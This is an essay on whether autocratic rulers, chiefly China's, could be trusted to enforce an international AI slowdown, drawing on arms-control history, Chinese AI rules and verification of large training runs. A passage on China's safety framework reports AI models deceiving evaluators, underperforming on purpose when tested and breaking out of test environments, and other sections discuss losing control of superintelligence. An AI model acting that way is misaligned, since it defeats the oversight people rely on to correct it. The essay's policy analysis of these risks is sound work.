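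A ruler's power also makes it less likely that his subordinates will cheat without him. Suppose an elected leader has a 10 per cent chance of ordering a violation, and if he does not, there is a 20 per cent chance that some company or agency will commit one anyway. The total risk of a violation is 28 per cent. An autocrat might have a 30 per cent chance of ordering a violation but only a 2 per cent chance that his subordinates will commit one if he does not. His total is 31 per cent, so he is almost as risky a partner as the elected leader. If his chance of ordering a violation were also 10 per cent, his total would fall to 12 per cent, making him a much safer partner.

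Both opposed claims about autocrats can therefore be right, depending on how likely the ruler is to want to cheat. Strong control at home makes rulers more reliable if they want to keep an agreement and more dangerous if they don't.

### Why power over others does not bind the ruler

A ruler who can impose any rule on his country can also lift it, so nobody can hold him to a promise later, even if he sincerely wants it to be binding. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, illustrated it with the debts of English kings. The Stuart kings of the seventeenth century obtained most of their loans by threat and repaid them late, on terms they chose. A loan of 1604–05 raised £111,891, nominally for one year, and the Crown still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609.

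After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Over the next nine years, government borrowing grew more than tenfold. North and Weingast argue that lenders trusted the Crown more because it had become less able to break its agreements.

An autocrat's order to stop AI research has the same weakness as a Stuart king's promise to repay a loan. If he has the power to issue the order without opposition, he also has the power to withdraw it, and he can do so secretly.

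An autocrat's defenders can reply that he has good reasons to keep his word even if nobody forces him to. A ruler who expects to govern for another twenty years will need other states to trust him again. He also faces no election that could replace him with an opponent of the agreement, whereas the United States left the Iran deal after a change of president. Suppose other states' trust is worth 1 unit a year to a ruler, and breaking a promise would bring a one-time gain of 10 units. If he values each year at 95 per cent of the one before, future trust is worth 19 units to him and he keeps the promise. At 80 per cent, it is worth only 4 and he breaks it.

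North and Weingast accept that reputation restrains rulers but doubt that it is enough. Early modern kings were often at war, and when their survival was in danger they cared less about future loans and more about getting money immediately. Some rulers also betrayed their lenders once they had found others. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began lending on a larger scale. A modern autocrat who had hoped to rule for a long time could make a similar choice if he feared a coup or a military defeat.

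Secrecy further weakens the argument from reputation, because a ruler's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the violation. Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for eighteen years and broke the BWC for more than seven of them without losing the credit for signing it. A long time in office gives a ruler more reason to avoid getting caught, but he can do that either by complying or by hiding the violation better.

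A ruler's long tenure may not help produce agreements, either. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the American political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as unrest or a change of leader, can make arms control possible between adversaries. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 seems to fit, since Moscow afterwards accepted inspections it had long refused.

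Institutional limits do not guarantee good faith either. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, agrees with North and Weingast that such limits help on average, but shows that they are neither necessary nor sufficient. Credibility depends on whether the people who can block a decision want the promise kept. England's credibility after 1688 rose and fell with which party controlled Parliament and the ministries. In France, a 1715 proposal for limited government was meant to make it easier to repudiate the royal debt. By the same reasoning, a legislature opposed to an AI slowdown would do little to protect it, and a single ruler could be a reliable partner if he had strong reasons of his own to keep it.

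Stasavage also explains why an autocrat cannot easily solve the problem by handing the decision to someone else. Eighteenth-century writers often thought that a national bank could work only in a republic or a limited monarchy, because an absolute king could revoke its privileges whenever he liked. An autocrat could do the same to an independent AI regulator. Foreign inspectors constrain him more, because although he can expel them too, other governments would notice.

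### Why states refuse inspectors

States that want an arms agreement are usually reluctant to admit inspectors, even if inspections can make their promises believable. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they are reluctant because the access that reassures the other side also exposes weaknesses it could exploit in a war or an arms race.

They work this out in a model of two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each period, secret arming costs an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the watching state still notices the attempt with probability τ. An agreement saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict, and the watching state can offer up to the whole of this saving, S, as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a discount for time, an agreement can deter cheating only if:

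(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × B − k

Here B is how much better off the cheater would be with new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. The cheater risks the reward even if it succeeds, because in the model everyone learns of the new weapons once it has them. The faster a state can build a forbidden weapon and the more it would gain, the more closely the other party has to watch it.

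This sets a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, beyond which the watching state learns so much about its rival that it would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

Between the world wars the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so nobody needed inspectors. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections, because a country could quickly turn its conscripts and civilian aircraft to military use. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it feared that France would then stop believing in British protection. The United States worried that inspections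 would show Japan how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

Elected governments have also refused inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a more closed state has more to lose from granting them the same access. They compare two imaginary countries. In the first, a free press already reports on the economy and the armed forces, and civilian companies own the sites that inspectors would visit. In the second, the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. Inspectors there might learn about corruption, economic trouble or discontent among officers, which the government wants to hide from its own people as well as from foreigners.

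Coe and Vaynman's strongest example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The security office that had concealed his weapons programmes also guarded him. He had reason to fear inspectors, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Most of the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind. But Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that without this fear Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Saddam had also lost hope that the sanctions would end, and Bush may have decided to invade anyway.

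The comparison of open and closed states is persuasive, but it rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Coe and Vaynman predict that more open rivals will reach more agreements, and they leave that prediction for later research to test.

A ruler's power can make inspections easier to accept when the secrets at risk belong to his subordinates. In the 1980s the Soviet political leadership concluded that the military was resisting missile inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled it. The Americans, who had first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, decided they could not accept such visits themselves. The two sides settled on narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. An autocrat may be well placed to accept inspections that only embarrass his generals, but he is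 much less likely to accept any that endanger his own rule.

The same difficulty would affect an AI agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an arrangement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. One data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so records of how its chips were used could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise compute and which sites are used for secret work. Each side might then share less, which would leave the other less sure of its compliance and lead it to ask for more access.

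Governments decide how much doubt to accept partly on political grounds. In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspectors.

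### What happens after detection

Better inspections raise p, but they cannot deter a ruler who expects no serious penalty. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in "After Detection—What?" (Foreign Affairs, January 1961) that the arms control debate paid too much attention to catching violators and too little to what would follow. He warned that a state will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*).

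Iklé distinguished restorative from punitive military responses. A restorative response returns the balance to what it would have been without the agreement, for instance by rebuilding the weapons the injured state gave up. He summed up the cheater's view of this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the model, L is then 0 and the threshold is 1, so a state can expect to gain by cheating unless detection is certain. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. To make this threat believable, the injured state has to show that it would accept heavier military spending and the risks of a faster arms race.

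He was pessimistic that governments would do so, because the injured state may value other policies more than punishing a past violation, and people around the world soon forget. The muted Western response to the Soviet germ-weapons programme nearly thirty years later largely matched his prediction. Koch and colleagues present their study of four violations, including the Krasnoyarsk radar, as an answer to his question. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is critical of arms control in general, argues that American governments are usually reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the negotiations.

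Roberts adds that a treaty with many members does not necessarily have many enforcers. Arab and other Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them. Some governments also find it easier to dispute American evidence than to join sanctions. However, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States in the 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea's leaders.

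One advantage of an AI agreement between two states is that each would feel directly threatened by the other's cheating. But some of the obvious penalties are already in use. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and this cannot deter cheating if China will face the restriction whether or not it complies. Washington would have to relax the restriction first and then threaten to restore it.

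A reward for compliance would strengthen the threat, because a detected cheater would lose it. If the reward is R, the detection probability at which cheating stops being worthwhile falls from G/(G + L) to G/(G + L + R). With G at 10, L at 5 and R at 5, it falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, proposes something similar in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays. States that followed agreed safety standards would keep their access to advanced chips, while violators could lose that access and then face tariffs, financial restrictions and, in extreme cases, military action. He wants clear triggers for each step, and Daley also thinks the parties should agree on the consequences in advance. Settling these terms beforehand would make it harder for a government to ignore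 a violation, although the injured state would still have to decide to carry out the threat.

### What a ruler believes about AI

Penalties of this kind might deter a ruler who expects AI to bring him useful but temporary advantages, but they would do little to deter one who thinks the first state to build a sufficiently powerful system will dominate the others. If L stays at 5, the threshold is 0.95 when G is 100 and 0.995 when G is 1,000. A violator who expected to win so much could also expect nobody to be strong enough to punish him afterwards.

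In theory, near-certain detection could still make an agreement possible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this is true however great the temptation to cheat, provided inspections don't harm security, because a state that immediately sees its rival cheating is no worse off than if it had never signed. Daley is less hopeful about AI because a state that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival in time to respond. He also notes that it would be too late to discover a forbidden model after developers had trained and copied it.

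It is uncertain whether any AI system would be so decisive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed one. The defender could hide its weapons, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or deliver bombs without missiles. If he is right, G has a limit. But Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken belief in a decisive lead would tempt a ruler just as much as a correct one.

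A government that believes AI will be very powerful may also fear it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine a race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that a system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would also be an extreme danger to the state that built it, if that state lost control. Such a system would probably have to improve very quickly to gain that advantage, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.

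They call the result a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Cheating on a rival that complies would therefore lower a state's payoff from 10 to 2, so G is −8 in the simple model. When G is negative, a state never gains by cheating, even if nobody would ever find out. A ruler who saw his choice this way would still race if he expected his rival to race, but he would not want to exploit a rival's restraint.

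Katzke and Futerman assume these payoffs, so they cannot show that any real ruler shares them. The next table uses different invented numbers to show how much the answer depends on a ruler's estimate of the danger. A decisive system that he controls is worth 100 to him, and losing control of it counts as a loss of 1,000. L is 5 throughout.

| What the ruler believes | G | Cheating pays if p is below |
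|---|---|---|
| AI brings a modest advantage | 10 | 0.67 |
| AI is decisive and he will certainly control it | 100 | 0.95 |
| AI is decisive, with a 5 per cent chance of losing control | 45 | 0.90 |
| AI is decisive, with a 15 per cent chance of losing control | −65 | Cheating never pays |

In this example, G turns negative once the ruler estimates the chance of losing control at more than about 9 per cent. Two rulers with the same weapons, police and treaty obligations could therefore behave in opposite ways because one thinks losing control is slightly more likely.

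A ruler's fear of the other side matters too. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers a Chinese lead as bad as losing control, it will build the system despite the danger to humanity. A Chinese leader could reason the same way about the United States. If verification lowered the chance of a secret rival project from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, restraint would become the safer choice.

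An autocrat would also have to consider what AI could do to his position at home. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligent system could overpower the rest of their own state, and they see this as a threat to American democracy. An autocrat who expected to control the system himself might want that power. But if he feared that the head of the project or a general would control it instead, he would have a personal reason to stop the work.

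Even a ruler who feared superintelligence might be tempted by smaller violations. He could believe the final system would be uncontrollable and still think a model slightly beyond the agreed limit was safe and useful. G would then be positive at each early step and negative later, and he might not know when to stop.

The case for trusting an autocrat to keep to an AI slowdown therefore depends heavily on what he believes about the risk, which other governments cannot observe. Chinese statements about keeping AI under human control do not prove that China's leaders fear the risk, because a government that planned to cheat could make the same statements. A ruler's beliefs may also depend on advisers with something to gain. Brezhnev heard about the need for germ weapons from the men who wanted to build them, and the scientists running a secret AI project would have similar reasons to tell their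 ruler that they could control the AI. A ruler would give better evidence of his beliefs by restricting his own most advanced developers before any treaty required it, since he would be giving up something valuable.

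## Could an autocrat make his own AI developers slow down?

The Chinese government has not publicly ordered any company to stop training more capable AI models, so nobody knows how well such an order would work. But it has made rules on what AI companies may offer the public, and the largest companies have obeyed them quickly. It has also banned profitable activities in other industries. Outsiders could estimate how much activity continued after two of these bans, on bitcoin mining and on the production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer.

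### What China's binding rules cover

The main binding text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. An earlier draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching a service. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final version requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The government seems to have worried most about chatbots that could spread opinions or help people organise.

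Providers must also register their products. A company that offers its own model must complete a full filing, while one that builds an app on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler registration with the local regulator, according to a November 2026 guide by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Regulators can also inspect a model's training data, the labels on that data, and its algorithms. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that regulators can therefore examine how a company trained its model, even though the duty arises only because the company offers a public service.

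These powers have delayed products. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the measures, then released several major ones after August. This is the nearest China has come to slowing AI by regulation, but the companies could keep training their models while they waited to release them.

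### What the rules leave alone

The measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses AI without offering it to the public. Jincheng Tongda & Neal conclude that a tool used only by a firm's own staff generally falls outside them, although laws on personal data and trade secrets still apply. This is a very large gap for a slowdown, because Choussat and Khoja's main target was autonomous AI research, which takes place inside companies. A Chinese developer could have thousands of AI agents working on its next model and would not have to file anything with the CAC under the measures until it launched something.

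Nobody outside the company has a right to watch the training either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and with checks that begin when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. American law does not require this, and China has not proposed it. According to Zhao, Chinese regulators can examine training data, algorithms and risks before launch, but no independent evaluator has continuing access during development. By the time a company applies to launch a model, it may have been using the model internally for months.

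The rules are also hard to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical settings, or weights, so that anyone can download and run them. Zhao notes that publishing weights may not clearly count as offering a service to the public, and a developer can't recall the copies. Beijing began to address this in October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover transferring a model or installing it on foreign servers, but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, have already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Export controls let a government decide who gets a model, but they don't limit how capable a model domestic developers can build next.

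### Guidance on the more dangerous risks

Chinese officials discuss the dangers that a slowdown would address. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), issued by the national standards committee TC260 under the CAC's guidance, warns that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement, possibly faster than people can foresee or control. It describes models that deceive their evaluators, perform badly on purpose when they detect a test, and break out of test environments into real systems.

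The framework is guidance, however. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman described its contents as recommendations. The framework asks developers to check safety during training, but Zhao points out that it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to see whether they do. Its stated first priority is promoting AI innovation and development, so a company that ignored the safety advice and trained a dangerous model as fast as it could would still be following the framework's advice on growth.

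Guidance may later become law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that regulators, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei worked together on the previous version, and suggested that it could be a foundation for future policy. China is now drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. SBS News' *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reports that on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up legislation on AI from development to use, including data and computing resources. A law that required a permit for large training runs would give Beijing the power it now lacks. The official who announced the plans also promised zones with looser rules where companies could experiment, which suggests that the agency does not want to slow them all down.

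### How firms obeyed the companion rules

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes the requirements. Providers may not design a service to make people emotionally dependent, must remind users to take a break after two hours, and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Providers also need a safety assessment when they launch a service or reach a million registered users. App stores must check for the required filing, and penalties rise from warnings to fines and suspension.

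The rules took effect on 15 July. Tencent had removed custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant by the end of June. Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) reports that on 4 July ByteDance and Alibaba told users of their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, that they would do the same on the 15th. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users that spring and Qwen 166 million. The removals caused a good deal of anger, as some users had spent years talking to these characters, a few of which imitated dead relatives.

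The rules did not ban companion characters for adults, so the companies gave up more than the text required. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, explains that regulators had not yet published detailed standards and developers did not know how to comply. A large Chinese firm facing a vague rule would evidently rather remove a feature than risk a violation. That would help a ruler who wanted a slowdown, because companies might hold back even if he had not defined every forbidden experiment.

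Compliance was weaker outside the largest apps. Just Security found that smaller apps kept their characters running, and ByteDance sent users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, built around such characters. Chinese media said that Maoxiang had review and anti-addiction systems, but its privacy policy said only that it "may" check users' ages. Children can also get past identity checks by registering with an adult's number.

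Companion characters were also a minor part of these firms' business. A slowdown would require the same firms to stop improving the models they expect their future income to depend on, so they would have far more reason to try to evade it.

A more relevant example came in November. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' ability to attack computer systems, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship private. The commerce ministry had proposed in October to ban the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, but the ban was still a draft. Reducing a model's abilities is closer to a slowdown than removing a feature from an app. The firms may have had other motives, since hackers had just used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.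 Another developer, Z.AI, had taken precautions with an open model in August, before the draft appeared.

None of these measures appears to have slowed the training of a flagship model, but American measures have. Z.AI's next large model is behind schedule, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad and expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if a US rule of 19 November cuts off that supply. A shortage of compute can evidently hold back Chinese developers, and Beijing could also impose one.

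### The ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers day and night to solve numerical puzzles and earn new coins. In early 2021 China had more miners than any other country. On 21 May a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown, citing financial risk. Provinces closed mines over the following weeks, and in September the central government ordered an end to mining nationwide.

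The large mines quickly shut or moved abroad. The world's total mining power, which anyone can estimate from how fast the network solves its puzzles, fell by roughly half between May and early July. No democracy has closed an industry of that size so fast.

Estimating how much mining remained in China is harder. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of world mining from the internet addresses miners use to connect to the pools that share out their earnings. It put China's share at 46 per cent in April 2021, zero in July and August, and 22 per cent in September. In January 2022 the share was still 21 per cent, second only to the United States. Miners could not have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month, so the centre concluded that many had never stopped and had used foreign proxy servers to hide their location.

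These figures are rough, because the centre sees only some of the mining pools and false addresses can make its estimates too high or too low. But mining certainly continued. Hashrate Index, an industry tracker that uses a different method, put China's share at about 14 per cent in October 2025, more than four years after the ban.

Cryptocurrency miners use so much electricity that local officials can hardly overlook them, but some officials helped them. Xiao Yi, the party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, gave a mining company subsidies and electricity, and had his staff falsify statistics to hide how much it used. Most of this happened before the national ban but after Beijing had begun to discourage mining. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for this and for taking bribes, but the mine had run for years before Beijing punished him.

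Incomplete compliance might matter much more in AI than it did in cryptocurrency mining. China's government wanted less financial speculation and lower electricity use, and it got much of both even though a fifth of the world's mining stayed in the country. If a similar share of China's AI compute escaped a slowdown and one determined developer controlled it, that might be enough to train a forbidden model.

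### The gas that should have disappeared

Factories once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, and China reported that it had stopped in 2007. The amount in the atmosphere should then have fallen steadily, even as old refrigerators and buildings released what they still contained.

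In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed sharply. Annual world emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012. The pattern pointed to new production, probably in eastern Asia. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. One manufacturer said that a local environmental officer telephoned before inspections so that he could shut the factory.

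A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol traced the emissions using wind data and gas concentrations measured on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. It found in 2019 that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The monitors could not cover all of China, so the rest may have come from other parts of the country or from abroad.

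Beijing inspected foam makers across the country, closed illegal producers and tightened its controls on the ingredients. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, no higher than before the increase began. The authorities reported far less illegal production than the air measurements implied, so their figures alone would have given foreign governments little reason to believe the problem was solved, but the monitors confirmed that it was.

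Nobody has shown that China's central government wanted this production or knew how much there was. The evidence suggests that China's leaders were trying to comply with the treaty while Chinese factories made thousands of tonnes of a banned gas every year. The illegal production lasted at least five years before scientists noticed it, and most of it had stopped about a year after they published their findings. Beijing was able to enforce the ban once it knew where to look and embarrassment had pushed it to act. Until then, local officials had not told Beijing about the production, and some were tipping off the factories.

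### How a treaty could fail inside a one-party state

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would halt development of the most powerful AI models for twenty years. Each country would enforce the halt through a national regulator politically independent enough to stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. One objection is that, given how Chinese institutions work, this design would fail in China in four places: the regulator, local government, the companies and the national leadership.

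Chinese regulators lack political independence, so under pressure they might overlook an unreported training run, then a rigged safety test, until they were helping a company build something forbidden. The usual example of this dependence is from November 2020, when regulators halted a record share sale by Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, two days before trading was due to start, after Ma had criticised them in public. The case shows that Chinese regulators follow the Party's priorities, but it is also evidence that the state could enforce a slowdown, because it stopped one of the country's most powerful businessmen almost overnight. The regulators' dependence would be a serious weakness only if the leadership lost interest in the agreement or never had any.

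The objection about local government is better supported. Provincial and city leaders gain promotion and revenue from growth, so they might protect an AI company that brought them investment and prestige. During the campaign against smog between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The CFC-11 came mainly from around the same two provinces in some of the same years, so a national campaign against one pollutant did not stop people evading the rules on another. Local officials would be more tempted to protect an AI data centre than a foam workshop, although Beijing would also notice a data centre more easily.

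The companies might also find technical ways around a limit based on training compute. In one scenario, a laboratory trains several models just below the limit, partly on smuggled chips, and then merges them into a much more capable one. This may not work, because merging separately trained models has usually brought modest gains. The general worry is still sound, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, and they can improve a finished model by giving it longer to reason. Even an honest regulator would miss both kinds of improvement if the limit were out of date.

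Lastly, the leadership could decide to break the treaty. On this argument, China has a reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but that reason will weaken as its own chip factories improve. Moonshot's dependence on rented foreign computing shows that foreign leverage exists today, although American chip restrictions have already used up part of it.

The argument is weakest in its proposed remedies. One is to control local officials and companies through greater central supervision, perhaps with a role for the Party committees inside large firms. That would probably work, as central inspection teams did against smog, but it would also strengthen the national leadership, whose possible cheating is the gravest risk according to the same argument. Another is to copy China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese regulators. This precedent is weaker than it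 sounds, because China is a recognised nuclear power and accepts inspection voluntarily, at civilian plants it has offered. Inspectors there have no authority to look for a military programme.

### Firms, officials and the ruler's own project

A Chinese leader who sincerely wanted a slowdown would be well placed to impose it on his AI companies. Perhaps a dozen companies matter, compared with thousands of miners and foam makers, and the government knows where those companies are. It can withhold licences, cut off their electricity and arrest their executives, and no court will stop it. The companies' behaviour in July suggests that most would comply before the government took such steps. Beijing would find it harder to track a company's work on rented computers abroad, because it would need help from the host countries' governments.

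An autocrat's power is less useful against officials who ignore violations. He can dismiss or imprison them, as happened to Xiao Yi, but only if someone tells him what they are hiding. Employees, neighbours and local journalists are best placed to do this, but in China they take a considerable risk if they accuse an official. Enforcement also tends to come in campaigns, which leaves time for evasion between them. Foreign inspectors could partly solve these problems by taking measurements of AI activity that local officials could not alter. These would help a Chinese leader who wanted his orders obeyed, just as missile verification gave Gorbachev a check on his own officers.

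An autocrat's power over companies and officials offers no protection against a military project that he has ordered himself. In China, the CAC's rules on public AI services do not apply to such a project, and the army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The ruler could assign chips and electricity to the project, bring in engineers from commercial laboratories and forbid anyone to mention it. The threat of prison that would deter a local official from hiding a company's illegal data centre could also deter him from revealing a military one. If the army were running the project against orders, as the Russian military apparently did after Yeltsin's decree, a stronger ruler might be able to stop it. But when the ruler has ordered the project, the commitment problem applies in full, because nobody else has the power to stop it.

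A successful slowdown of China's commercial developers could even make a secret government project easier. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all stopped training larger models, that would free up thousands of skilled engineers and many chips, which the government could move to secret work.

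## Would a secret AI project be harder to hide than a secret weapons laboratory?

A ruler who ordered a forbidden AI model would need chips, electricity, a building and people who knew how to train it. A large AI project would have more conspicuous equipment than the Soviet germ-weapons programme, which would give foreign governments better physical evidence to look for. But it could finish much sooner and might need far fewer people, leaving those governments less time to find the evidence and fewer insiders to hear from.

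### Buildings, power and suppliers

A germ-weapons plant can look like an ordinary factory. As Daley points out, the same fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. The plant's size and electricity use need not attract attention.

A data centre for training the most capable AI models is harder to overlook than a weapons laboratory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, assuming that the cheat is a well-resourced state. According to its 2025 version, 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chips researchers often use as a unit of computing power, draw about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts.

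But electricity will become a weaker clue. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before, so after three years the same computation would need only about 32 megawatts. A state could also generate the power away from the public grid. If it built underground, foreign analysts might detect the digging but be unable to tell whether it was for a data centre.

AI chips are also harder to buy discreetly than the nutrients and anthrax strains that Iraq ordered from Western suppliers. Only a few producers make advanced AI chips, and Choussat and Khoja argue in AI Frontiers that a factory that makes them would be hard to hide. But some of those factories are in China, so an American count of Chinese-made chips would depend on Beijing granting access.

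| Feature | Germ-weapons programme | Large AI project | Harder to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Ordinary laboratories and drug factories | Data centre with thousands of chips | AI project |
| Electricity | Nothing unusual | About 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s | AI project |
| Suppliers | Many sellers of common goods | A few chip makers | AI project, unless the state makes its own chips |
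| Civilian use of the same equipment | Medicines, vaccines, food | Commercial AI services | Neither |
| Staff | About 65,000 in the Soviet Union, 500 in Iraq | Uncertain, and likely to fall as AI does more research | Germ weapons on the Soviet scale |
| Time needed | Years | Months, once the chips are in place | Germ weapons |
| Evidence left afterwards | Spores, seed stocks, contaminated equipment | Computer files and records | Germ weapons |

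The last row matters for any inspector who arrives late. Meselson's team found signs of inhaled anthrax in preserved tissue thirteen years after the Sverdlovsk accident, and nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. But Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) note in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that computations leave no such physical trace, so a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that ran a chatbot.

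### Vaynman and Volpe's two tests

Visible equipment is useful evidence only if outsiders can tell what it is for. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) propose two tests of how hard it will be to control a technology with military and civilian uses.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the equipment looks different, whether states develop and deploy it differently for the two purposes, and how quickly they can convert one version into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Intrusive inspections are more necessary when distinguishability is low, but they become more dangerous as integration rises, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon learns about many other things.

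The history of missile limits shows how being able to tell weapons from civilian technology can affect whether governments reach an agreement. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in the mid-1960s, when Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspectors at both missile and space facilities, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were kept in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and used separate launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

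Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period. They put five in what they call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and inspection would reveal too much: biology since 1953, cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles and modern spacecraft. The BWC is the only agreement on any of the five, and it has no inspectors. Nuclear plants that serve power stations also look like those that serve bombs, but both are separate from most other military and commercial activity, which helps explain why states let IAEA inspectors in.

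AI is not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control it "will face insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike, and inspectors who examined one system's code could learn about many other weapons and products.

Their own results give some reason to doubt this forecast. Chemical weapons score the same as modern germ weapons on both tests. Both resemble civilian products, only specialised military units use them, and the related civilian industry is enormous. Yet the CWC has intrusive inspections and the BWC has none, so something besides the technology must explain the difference. AI is a harder case than chemistry, though, because armed forces will probably use it almost everywhere.

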